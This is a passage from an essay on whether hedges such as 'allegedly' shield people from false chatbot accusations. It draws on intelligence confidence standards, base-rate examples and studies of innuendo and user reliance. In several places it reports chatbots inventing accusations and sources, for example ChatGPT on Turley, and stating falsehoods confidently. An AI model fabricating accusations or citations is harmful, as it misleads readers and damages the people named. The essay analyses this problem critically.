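NIU traces the American rule against putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence to senior officials' complaints that such sentences were confusing. In 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence told analysts working on the most important products, including the President's daily briefing, to state the two separately. ODNI extended the rule to all analysts in 2015, but NIU found that the confusion continued. One analyst suggested on an internal forum that the agencies were trying to use a single scale for ideas that needed at least two.

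The difficulty arises partly because the likelihood and confidence scales are not independent. In NIU's invented examples, an analyst can sensibly write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but not "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence, because such poor evidence cannot justify near certainty. By the same reasoning, "Delphine Orrick stole money from the club (low confidence)" is even worse, because it states the theft as fact.

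The parent could take "low confidence" to mean that the theft probably didn't happen, which would be reassuring, or that the system has some evidence against Orrick, but not much. If officials who receive intelligence briefings for a living have trouble with this distinction, a parent reading a chatbot's answer will probably not do better.

The agencies have disagreed about what the confidence levels mean. According to a 2019 NIU paper that became public in 2024, most used high, moderate and low, and all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. But some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper set out four options: better guidance, a more rigorous version of the levels, a replacement for them, or no change.

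In Britain, PHIA's analysts use a standard tool to assess their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. They then add a statement explaining the source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. A reader who doesn't know what "low confidence" means can still learn from this statement, for example, that the whole assessment rests on one source with a grudge.

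In the American system too, the label is the smallest part of what analysts owe their readers. Under ODNI's rules they must also:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, which can include how old the information is, how the source came by it, and whether the source has a motive to mislead;
- separate the information they have from their own assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong;
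- identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when the uncertainty is large;
- where appropriate, name developments that would make them more or less certain.

If a chatbot had to meet these requirements for the invented accusation, it would have no sources to describe, because no source accuses Orrick. It would have to label the theft as an assumption, with no information to set beside it. The alternative explanations would include a namesake, a coincidence of the words "treasurer" and "missing money" in the training text, and the suspicion in the parent's own question. An analyst who had written all that down would delete the accusation rather than rate it as a low-confidence judgement, because she would have no evidence to assess.

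A bare "low confidence" therefore leaves out the information that would have exposed the accusation as invented. Asking the chatbot for that information is at best a partial remedy, because a model can invent a source as easily as an accusation. ChatGPT, for example, invented the newspaper article it cited about Turley.

ODNI also says that analysts should include details that identify a person only when a specific analytic purpose requires it, and that agencies must have procedures for preventing and correcting errors in those details. This protects the person in the report as well as the reader, which confidence labels are not designed to do. But the directive does not cover purely law-enforcement information, so it would not apply to an ordinary police file on a theft from a swimming club.

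Kent's readers would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" as an answer, and threatened to go to somebody who knew less. When his office gave in, it avoided the word "estimate" and called the result a set of assumptions for planning. Once, it had to supply tables about weapons that did not yet exist, and it printed a warning in red across the tables themselves in case someone separated them from the cautionary text. Developers' tests put language models under similar pressure to guess, but chatbot users rarely see a comparable warning on a doubtful sentence.

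The intelligence standards are unproven as a remedy. Mandel and Irwin conclude from the experiments that the agencies' present methods do not give writers and readers a shared understanding of probability words. NIU found no demonstration that confidence levels accurately describe the uncertainty in a judgement. ODNI has a rating scale for grading reports against its standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether the method is reliable or valid and notes that the document describing it doesn't appear to be public. The duties to describe sources and consider alternatives are easier to defend than the labels, because a reader can use a description of the evidence without knowing any official scale.

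### What a reported accusation is worth: an invented example

To replace "possibly" with the actual probability, a provider would first have to know how often its system's accusations are true. That figure can be low even for a system that is nearly always right.

The following numbers are invented. One person in every 1,000 has really been accused of embezzlement. A chatbot correctly reports an accusation for 90 percent of these people, but it also reports one, falsely, for 1 percent of everyone else. If users ask about 100,000 people, the results are:

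| | Chatbot reports an accusation | Chatbot reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really accused | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Never accused | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The chatbot reports 1,089 accusations, of which 90 are real. The chance that a person it names has really been accused is therefore 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8 percent. The same calculation in probabilities is:

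(0.90 × 0.001) ÷ (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

This chatbot is right about 99 percent of the people users ask about, but roughly eleven out of every twelve accusations it reports are false. Real accusations are so rare that a small error rate among the 99,900 people who were never accused produces far more false reports than true ones. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people who have been accused, here 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 100, the chance that a reported accusation is real would rise from 8 to about 48 percent. Keeping the original base rate but cutting false reports to 0.1 percent of the people never accused would have nearly the same effect.

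An 8 percent chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "almost certainly not" on Kent's, and it falls into the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" on the British one. An accurate sentence about a person the chatbot has named would be "it is very unlikely that anyone has accused her of embezzlement". Few people would recognise this as a hedged version of "she has possibly been accused of embezzlement", although both describe the same evidence.

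Readers probably take "possibly" to mean a good deal more than 8 percent. Most of the Mauboussins' respondents put "real possibility" between 20 and 80 percent, 2.5 to 10 times that figure, though the word "real" may have raised their answers. Kent noticed that people in conversation often use plain "possible" for anything below 40, 30 or 20 percent, and a reader who understood it that way could take it to mean 8 percent. But people generally place "possible" above "unlikely", and the middle answer for "unlikely" in the University of Illinois survey was 20 percent.

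The 8 percent is also the chance that the person was accused of embezzlement, not that they committed it. If half of all real accusations were true, the chance that the person had embezzled anything would be about 4 percent, leaving aside embezzlers whom nobody has accused. A reader who goes straight from "possibly accused" to "possibly guilty" overlooks the chance that the accusation is false.

Printing "8 percent" next to the accusation would correct much of the misreading, if the experiments with climate and intelligence reports are a guide. But the provider would need to know the base rate, which differs between treasurers and schoolchildren and between countries. Even a parent who correctly worked out that the chance of theft was 4 percent might not keep Orrick on, since replacing her becomes the cheaper choice at 1 percent.

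If the chatbot reported no accusations, it would spare the 999 people whom nobody has accused but also withhold the 90 real accusations. Checking each report against an actual source could keep most of the 90 and remove most of the 999. Adding "possibly" to all 1,089 reports would not help readers tell the true ones from the false ones.

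## Whether a qualified accusation still damages a person

A parent who understands "allegedly" can still think worse of Orrick after reading the accusation. Psychologists have studied this kind of reaction for more than forty years, usually by telling people something bad about a stranger, varying the wording, and asking what they think of the stranger. Some researchers also ask whether people believe the statement, and their belief doesn't always match their opinion of the stranger.

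### Why raising the matter counts as evidence

A question such as "Did Delphine Orrick steal from the club?" asserts nothing, so it commits the speaker to even less than "possibly" does. The denial "Delphine Orrick did not steal from the club" asserts that she is innocent. Yet both can be innuendo, a damaging suggestion that the speaker never asserts. *Incrimination through innuendo* (Wegner, Wenzlaff, Kerker and Beattie, 1981) compared headlines that made a damaging claim about someone outright with headlines that asked about it, headlines that denied it, and neutral headlines. Readers tended to infer guilt from the questions and even from the denials, according to the summary in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982).

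Swann and his co-authors explain this with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice: people in conversation rely on each other to say only what they have evidence for. Someone who overhears a judge ask a boy why he hit his teacher will assume the judge knows he did it, without asking how. For the same reason, "Orrick may have stolen money" suggests the speaker had some grounds for naming her.

To test the idea, the researchers recorded interviews between pairs of women students. The interviewer asked six prepared questions, which assumed either that the other woman was outgoing (how would she liven up a party?) or that she was shy (when had she felt left out of a group?). The researchers then asked 155 male students at the University of Texas to rate her from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more outgoing. Students who had only a few invented background details gave her 4.40 on average.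 Two other groups heard only the questions, without her answers. Those who heard the questions about being outgoing gave her 4.98, and those who heard the questions about shyness gave her 3.77.

The students noticed that the questions were slanted, rating their bias at 5.24 out of 7, but those who saw more bias tended to have more extreme opinions of the woman. They apparently assumed that nobody would ask such one-sided questions without knowing something about her.

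In a second experiment, with 198 students, the researchers removed that assumption by telling half the students that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. Among students who heard only the questions, the effect disappeared, with average ratings of 4.10 after the outgoing questions and 4.12 after the shy ones. Students who were not told about the fishbowl gave average ratings of 5.05 and 3.74.

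The assumption may not be the whole explanation. Of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl, 59 said afterwards that the interviewer had known nothing about the woman, although most of the 99 had heard her answers and could have judged her by those. Calling someone shy is also much less serious than calling her a thief. Still, the fishbowl experiment is relevant to hedges because it shows what kind of information can cancel an innuendo. The students stopped drawing conclusions when they learned that nothing about the woman had prompted the questions.

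Much the same is true of an invented accusation, since the model didn't base it on any evidence about Orrick. But the parent can't learn this from any of the usual hedges.

Students who heard a woman answer questions about being outgoing rated her as more outgoing, whether or not they knew that the questions had been chosen at random. People usually go along with what a question takes for granted. Swann and colleagues reviewed 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that the people answering had accepted the premise 97 percent of the time, whether or not it was true of them. A chatbot may go along with a parent's suspicion in the same way, and the parent may then take its reply as independent evidence.

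Listeners can stop assuming that a speaker has good grounds for a claim if they have a specific reason to suspect that speaker. Dodd and Bradshaw, in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed people slides of a road accident and then asked them leading questions about it. People later "remembered" things that the questions had only presupposed when the questions had no named source, but not when the researchers attributed the same questions to a lawyer for the defendant.

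Another courtroom experiment had a less reassuring result. In 1990, psychologists gave 105 mock jurors the record of a rape trial in which a lawyer's question implied that either the complainant or an expert witness had a bad reputation. The jurors rated the expert as less credible after such a question, even if the expert had denied the suggestion or the judge had upheld an objection to it. Their ratings of the complainant did not change, and it isn't clear why. The jurors were also judging credibility, whereas the people who saw the slides were recalling an accident. But at least some listeners hold an unsupported question against a witness even when they know the questioner is trying to win a case.

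A chatbot has no client to defend and no grudge against the treasurer, so the parent can't discount its accusation for the most familiar reason, that the speaker would gain from it. How much people trust a statement because a machine produced it is a separate question.

### Adding "allegedly"

Questions and denials are only loosely similar to the hedges that chatbots use. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) tested much closer wording: "allegedly", "supposedly", "people say" and "is believed to have". They noted that there was little earlier evidence on how such wording affects judgements of people.

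In their first experiment, 32 German adults, mostly young women, saw photographs of 64 strangers and heard an invented sentence about each one. Half the strangers got a neutral sentence, for instance that he had visited clients. A quarter got an accusation stated as fact, such as "He bullied his apprentice", and a quarter got a qualified one, such as "He is believed to have bullied his apprentice". The researchers varied which sentence went with which face, so differences in appearance could not explain the results. They also mixed in famous faces to make the strangers seem real.

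Each participant saw every face with its sentence six times. After a 15-minute break, they rated how much they liked each person on a five-point scale. They also saw the faces again without the sentences and pressed a button to indicate whether each person seemed negative or neutral to them, based on what they had learned. The second experiment repeated this procedure with 24 other people and fewer faces, and added good deeds, such as rescuing refugees.

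| | Accusation as fact | Accusation with qualifier | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged negative, first experiment | 95% | 93% | 7% |
| Judged negative, second experiment | 92% | 92% | 4% |
| Liking out of 5, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| Liking out of 5, second experiment | 2.16 | 2.16 | 3.29 |

In the first experiment, a flat accusation lowered liking for a stranger by 1.56 points compared with a neutral sentence, and a qualified accusation lowered it by 1.54. The researchers also report effect sizes, which run from 0 to 1 and show roughly how much of the variation in ratings a difference accounts for. For liking, the effect size was 0.85 for the difference between a flat accusation and a neutral sentence, and 0.013 for the difference between a flat and a qualified accusation.

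People took about 0.78 seconds to judge faces paired with qualified accusations, the same as for flat accusations and slightly less than for neutral statements. The researchers also measured an electrical response in the brain that occurs about half a second after a face appears and is stronger when people evaluate something emotionally. They had expected a qualifier to weaken this response, but it was equally strong with and without one.

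Caution may not explain why a qualified accusation still does damage. People may prefer to treat even a rumour as true because ignoring a warning about a dangerous person could put them at risk. If that were the reason, a qualifier should at least weaken the effect of good news, which carries no such danger. There was little sign of that in the second experiment, where participants judged people positively 83 percent of the time after a plain report of a good deed and 78 percent of the time after a qualified one, a difference too small to be reliable.

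These results are striking, but one weakness is that the qualifiers changed belief only slightly. A separate group of 38 people rated the trustworthiness of the statements from the first experiment on a scale from 1 to 11. Flat accusations averaged 6.65 and qualified ones 5.70. In the second experiment, where the participants themselves gave the ratings, the averages were 7.70 and 6.45. Qualified accusations therefore scored only about one point lower, and their ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale.

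Baum and colleagues answer this objection with a statistical test. If people trusted flat accusations more than qualified ones, the data from the first experiment were 42 times more likely than if they did not. This is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may still be small. The participants probably judged strangers harshly because of claims they half believed, not claims they had dismissed as false. This is hardly better for Orrick, because if "allegedly" lowers belief only slightly, it fails at an earlier step than the paper's title suggests.

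The two-button task might have missed a moderate softening of opinion, because it allowed only two answers and 95 percent of the flat accusations already produced a negative judgement. This problem is less serious because the liking scale had room to show a softening and showed none. The same statistical test also gave only moderate support to the idea that flat and qualified accusations lead to equally negative judgements. It favoured "no difference" by 4.6 to 1 in the second experiment and was inconclusive in the first.

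We also can't tell from the experiments whether people ignored the qualifier or had forgotten it by the time they judged the faces. Participants in the second experiment saw each sentence again with its qualifier when they rated how trustworthy it was, so their ratings don't show whether they had remembered the qualifier a few minutes earlier.

### Bad news from a distrusted newspaper

If "allegedly" failed because it is a mild word, a stronger reason for doubt might work. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020) used the publisher's reputation instead of a qualifier. They showed strangers' faces with invented headlines about each person's good, bad or neutral behaviour, on pages that copied the real website designs of eight well-known German news outlets. A separate group of students had rated four of the outlets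 as highly credible, including the public broadcaster's *Tagesschau*, and four as not credible, including the tabloid *Bild*.

The 30 participants, again mostly young women, saw each page five times and later rated the faces on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They predicted that people would discount what distrusted outlets published, but people did not. In the units of the statistical model, where zero means no effect, a bad headline from a trusted outlet shifted judgements by −8.35, and one from a distrusted outlet shifted them by −8.06. The difference was well within the margin of error.

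This time the participants' distrust was strong. They rated the two groups of outlets about three points apart on a five-point scale. In a separate eye-tracking check, 12 other people looked at the outlet's logo for an average of 0.9 seconds per page, so readers seem to notice where a story comes from. The researchers also considered whether judging each face 20 times had made people forget the sources, but the very first judgements followed the same pattern.

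Readers can distrust a newspaper and still believe a particular headline, however, and the researchers did not ask participants how likely each headline was to be true. Of the 29 people they interviewed afterwards, 27 expressed no doubt that the reports were authentic. A reader may think that *Bild* exaggerates but still assume that it has good grounds for calling someone a bully. The experiment therefore shows that a newspaper's poor reputation does not protect the person in the story, but it leaves open what would happen if readers rejected the story itself.

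In the brain activity measurements, negative headlines from distrusted outlets may have provoked a stronger early reaction than those from trusted ones. The researchers had not predicted this, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Qualifiers that did make a difference

A more explicit label can protect people, at least for a short time. In *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, Eggleston, Cook and Over (2022) showed 128 people, nearly all in Britain, made-up tweets that paired a face with a good or bad news story. Half the tweets carried the "disputed" tag that Twitter then used for doubtful stories. Participants first rated how believable each tweet was, then saw each face alone and rated how trustworthy it looked. Both scales ran from −50 to +50.

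The tag made tweets much less believable, lowering their average rating from 18 to −8. It also affected opinions of the people shown. Without the tag, participants rated faces from good stories 3.7 points more trustworthy than faces from bad stories. With the tag, the gap was only 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

In a second experiment with 128 new participants, the researchers put a ten-minute task between the tweets and the judgements. The tag then made no difference to the judgements, although it had lowered belief just as sharply when people first read the tweets. The gap between good and bad stories had shrunk to 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the tag had little damage to reduce, and a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

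Several things could explain why the tag worked at first and "allegedly" didn't. The tag lowered belief by about a quarter of the scale, compared with about a tenth for the qualifiers in the first Berlin experiment. It was also separate from the sentence and expressed somebody else's doubt about the claim, whereas "allegedly" is part of the claim. And the British participants had to rate how believable each tweet was as they read it, which must have made them think about whether it was true. Most people reading an AI's answer about a treasurer aren't asked for a rating, and the German participants answered other questions, such as whether the person's behaviour was common.

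The British result also somewhat overstates how well the tag would work on a real website, where some readers would not notice it. In each experiment, the researchers replaced 42 people who said they had not noticed the tag, about a quarter of everyone they tested.

Rumours become less believable when they come with a specific reason for doubt. *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) reports four experiments in which people believed gossip less if they learned of an innocent explanation for the behaviour or knew that the gossiper was competing with the person concerned. They believed it more if it came from several independent sources. This suggests that adding "The treasurer moved the money to a new account that month" would protect Orrick more than adding "allegedly". A chatbot could offer such an explanation only if it had facts about the club's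 accounts. A model that attributes an accusation to nonexistent "recent news reports" increases belief in it, as additional sources do.

*Gossip and reputation in everyday life* reports that people outside the laboratory overwhelmingly believed the gossip they heard. They believed it only slightly less when the gossiper's interests conflicted with the target's.

There is also some evidence that weaker wording does less damage than a direct claim. In *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2018) gave about 1,000 people versions of a mock newspaper article about a false conspiracy theory that blamed a company for the Zika epidemic in Brazil. One version set out the theory and attributed it to "concerned citizens". Another only quoted a politician asking who benefits. Both increased belief in the theory, but the politician's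 question increased it less.

The hint did less damage, so wording can matter. But the more damaging version was also hedged, since it attributed the theory to citizens. The hint may also be harder to take back. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes experiments in which false information was harder to correct when a news story had only implied it.

Hedge-like wording can also weaken an argument if readers doubt its source. Blankenship and Craig (2006), in *Language and persuasion*, found that adding tag questions, such as "isn't it?", made a message less persuasive when its source had low credibility. Their messages were arguments, not accusations, so the study is only indirect evidence that hedging protects the accused.

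### Students, strangers and ratings

Most of the evidence against hedges comes from small groups of students or young adults. Swann's participants were all men in Texas, studied more than forty years ago. The Berlin experiments had between 24 and 32 participants each. Those small numbers are less of a problem for measuring averages, because each person judged many faces under every condition and so served as their own comparison. But the narrow range of participants limits how well the results apply to older readers, or to people who have learned to be wary of chatbots.

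The broader effect of innuendo has also been found outside student samples. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that it lowered opinions of a fictional state senator in a sample that roughly matched the American population, and the Zika experiment was also large. But neither compared a flat accusation against a person with the same accusation plus "allegedly", and the Berlin experiments are still the closest to that comparison. The Center for Media Engagement notes that headlines can change how guilty readers think a criminal suspect is, but this concerns headlines in general rather than the word "allegedly".

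A second objection is that nobody in these experiments knew the accused or had to answer for their judgement. Baum and colleagues accept that people might take a qualifier more seriously if they cared about the person or if their opinion had consequences. Parents who have watched Orrick run the club for ten years would probably give her more credit than participants gave a stranger in a photograph. She would have more to fear from a new member or an employer in another town, who are also the people most likely to look her up. An employer's decision does have consequences, but they are mostly reasons to be cautious about her, as they were for the parent choosing a treasurer.

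The third objection is that a low rating does not by itself harm the person rated. Someone can press a button marked "negative" in a laboratory and still treat that person decently. Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* offers some evidence about how people act. It describes a computer game in which 126 biology students had to decide how to treat one another. Gossip influenced their decisions even when it contradicted their own observations.

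In another experiment, participants could lie about each other, and they kept private scores of one another's reputations. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* reports that bad gossip still lowered those scores. It lowered them further in a more competitive version, where people had more reason to speak badly of each other. None of this gossip was about crimes, and the games were played for small stakes. But the games suggest that doubtful information probably affects people's decisions as well as their ratings.

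### From belief to a lost job

Even a hedge that works much better than "allegedly" did in Berlin, and removes most of the reader's belief, may not protect the accused. For example, the parent would replace Orrick over a 1 percent risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer rejects any applicant it thinks has more than a 5 percent chance of past misconduct. It asks a chatbot about an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and the chatbot falsely connects her with a theft. An unhedged answer would leave the employer 60 percent sure that she did it, and a hedged answer 20 percent sure. That two-thirds reduction would be a large effect in an experiment, but the employer would reject her either way because both figures are above 5 percent. To prevent the rejection, the hedge would have to reduce the employer's belief by at least eleven twelfths.

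In the same example, even the hedged answer raises the odds nearly five times as much as it takes to reach the employer's 5 percent limit. Suppose the employer begins by assuming that 1 applicant in 1,000 has stolen from an organisation, which is odds of 1 to 999. The unhedged answer, which leaves the employer at 60 percent, multiplies those odds by about 1,500. The hedged answer, which leaves the employer at 20 percent, multiplies them by about 250, a sixth as much. Multiplying them by about 53 is enough to reach 5 percent.

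Employers differ in how cautious they are. Imagine ten of them, with limits of 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 30 and 50 percent, who all look up the same applicant:

| What the employers believe after reading | Employers who drop her |
|---|---|
| 60% chance that she stole | 10 of 10 |
| 20% chance | 8 of 10 |
| 8% chance | 5 of 10 |
| 4% chance | 2 of 10 |

Cutting readers' belief in an accusation by two thirds, from 60 to 20 percent, reduces the number of rejections by only a fifth. Most of the benefit comes from lowering belief below 20 percent, which is the reduction readers are least likely to make. In the experiments with climate and intelligence reports, many people took even "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to mean more than 20 percent.

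The hedge would protect her much more if the employers' limits were higher. Suppose the swimming club's rules allow the committee to expel a member only if it is more likely than not that she stole. The committee would expel Orrick if it thought the probability was 60 percent, but not if the hedge lowered that to 20 percent. A hedge can therefore protect someone in a formal procedure with a high standard of proof. But such a committee would normally ask for evidence before deciding, and if the accusation was invented it would find none, however the chatbot had worded it.

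Few people who look up a name follow a procedure like that. A rejected applicant will rarely learn the reason, so she cannot correct it.

The calculation also assumes that an accusation does harm only by changing how likely the reader thinks it is to be true. The Berlin experiments suggest that it can also do harm by making the reader dislike the accused. Participants trusted the qualified accusations slightly less than the unqualified ones but disliked the accused just as much. An employer could believe the chance of theft is only 2 percent, well under the limit, and still reject the applicant at the interview because the accusation left a poor impression.

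## When chatbots say they are unsure and whether users heed it

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which accusations to hedge. In a real chatbot, the same model produces both the hedges and the errors, so it may hedge a true statement and state a false one without qualification. For example, a chatbot might tell a parent, "Delphine Orrick became treasurer in 2019, I think, and stole money from the club", when the date is right but the theft never happened. The parent could reasonably conclude that only the date was in doubt.

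### Which claims get the hedge

A model can be well calibrated and still state many false claims with confidence. Take an invented chatbot that answers 100 questions about people and attaches one of two percentages to each answer:

| Stated certainty | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gap between certainty and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 15 | 20 points |
| 40% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 | 0 points |

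The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each one by the size of its group:

(50 ÷ 100 × 20) + (50 ÷ 100 × 0) = 10 percentage points

If the chatbot said 70 percent instead of 90, the error would fall to zero. But 15 of its 45 false answers would still be in the more confident group, mixed with 35 true ones. An employer who turns applicants away at a 5 percent risk would reject anyone falsely accused in those 15 answers, whether the chatbot said 70 percent or 90.

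In 2023, popular models rarely hedged unless asked to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With a plain prompt, only 5 percent of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Of the confident answers, 47 percent were wrong, compared with 68 percent of the doubtful ones, so the expressions of doubt were somewhat informative.

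Training on human preferences probably encouraged the confident tone. Zhou and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model, a program that scores answers during training by what people seem to prefer. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

Those models are long out of date, and some newer chatbots hedge often. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, the latest from October 2025. They searched for typical phrases and found uncertainty wording in 62 percent of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Hedging that often can give users good reason to stop paying attention to hedges. If 10 percent of the answers were wrong and every wrong one had a hedge, about five out of six hedged answers would still be right.

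A chatbot can also decline to answer. Its guessing rate is how often it guesses when it can't answer correctly. This differs from the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that knew 90 answers out of 100 and guessed at 5 of the other 10 would have a guessing rate of 50 percent and give 5 wrong answers. A model that knew only 40 and guessed at 6 of the other 60 would have a rate of 10 percent but give 6 wrong answers. For somebody like Orrick, the guessing rate may be the more relevant number, because the model can answer almost no questions about her from what it learned. A model may be more or less willing to guess about a person's crimes than about other facts, and the overall rate doesn't show which.

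Language models also assign probabilities to possible answers, a signal of doubt that researchers can read but users never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's judgements of the models' answers to exam and trivia questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about three times out of four. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher about six times out of ten, compared with five for guessing.

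The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also old. But their scores on this measure, from 0.75 to 0.78, are within the range Yona and colleagues gave for published methods in 2026. The ordinary explanations conveyed little of this signal to users. A provider could convey more of it by matching the wording to the probability, though a quarter of the comparisons would still be wrong.

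### What users do with a hedged answer

People respond to a chatbot's hedges, but many still accept the hedged claim. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first group saw only plain answers. For the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

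Overall, people agreed with 81 percent of the plain answers. Agreement was 75 percent in the first-person group and 78 percent in the impersonal group, and only the first of these differed reliably from the plain group. The researchers then looked separately at the questions the AI got right and wrong, an analysis they had not planned in advance:

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
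|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| An answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| An answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When a wrong answer came with a first-person hedge, 48 percent of people still submitted it as their own, compared with 67 percent when it came without one. Among people who never saw the AI's answer, 35 percent made the same mistakes, so the hedge removed much of the harm but not all of it.

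People in the first-person group also did better when the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, getting 44 percent of those questions right compared with 33 percent in the plain group. Seeing hedges on some answers apparently made them more careful with the others, which accounts for part of the benefit. This could help someone whom a chatbot accuses without a hedge, provided the reader has recently seen it hedge about something else.

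The difference between "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear" may matter more for accusations than it did for medicine. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the system had found conflicting information. "It's not clear whether Orrick stole money" could therefore suggest to the parent that there is evidence on both sides, when there is none on either. "I'm not sure" at least correctly attributes the doubt to the chatbot.

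Providers, however, have a reason to prefer impersonal hedges, even though first-person hedges were more effective. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 after first-person hedges, 3.25 after plain answers and 3.36 after impersonal hedges.

Readers also draw conclusions from a missing hedge. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Players saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90 percent of the confident openings and looked up about 90 percent of the doubtful ones. They also relied on nearly 90 percent of the plain statements, which expressed no certainty. If the chatbot hedges the date Orrick took office but not the alleged theft, readers like these will take the theft as certain.

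In longer versions of the game, players learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When the wording reliably matched the accuracy, they made the right choice 97 percent of the time. A separate group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on 73 percent of them. In the rounds where the wording was reliable, this group chose correctly only 86 percent of the time. These figures probably overstate players' performance somewhat, because the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth. Chatbot users, such as a parent who believes a false accusation, also rarely get such feedback.

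How much people rely on a hedged phrase can depend on what else the system has said. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play against two systems that both used moderately confident phrases like "I believe it's". People relied on these phrases more when they came from a system that usually sounded unsure than from one that usually sounded certain. If a chatbot has repeatedly said "I'm not sure", then "I believe Orrick was accused of theft" will sound like one of its firmer statements.

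A longer answer can partly offset the effect of a hedge. In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the answer sounded and how long the explanation was. People's confidence was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". But it also rose with length, even though longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The shortest answers had about 9 words, while the long ones had a median of 64 to 115, depending on the model.

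A hedge at the start of ChatGPT's false answer about Jonathan Turley would have had to compete with all the invented detail that followed.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People's confidence was then closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also answered the questions themselves, their own answers did not improve, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An employer reading about an unfamiliar applicant similarly has little knowledge with which to correct a doubtful claim.

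### Hedges in real conversations

People in an experiment may read more carefully than usual because they know someone will record their answers. Biswas and Lin looked at what users typed after a chatbot's answer in ordinary conversations. A language model labelled each reply by whether the user carried on, asked for evidence or disputed the answer. The only human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for asking and disputing.

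Users asked for evidence or objected in 28.7 percent of the exchanges that contained a claim they could check. Uncertainty wording made little difference. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and several other factors, the researchers found that the ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who carried on was 10 percent higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 4 percent higher. If 20 users asked for evidence for every 100 who carried on after an unhedged answer, about 22 would do so after a hedged one.

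These are associations, and chatbots may hedge more on questions that would have led to follow-ups anyway. The records also don't show what users do outside the chat. The study includes only answers that received a reply, so it would leave out a parent who took "I'm not sure" seriously, closed the window and rang the club. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hedges routinely lead users to ask for proof.

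### Warnings that cover every answer

General warnings have worked less well than hedges in the answer itself, although researchers have tested the warnings less. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half also saw a prominent notice with the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

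The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The margin of error is so wide that the notice could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also trusted the advice so little to begin with that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. A warning might do more for a parent who believes most of what a chatbot tells her.

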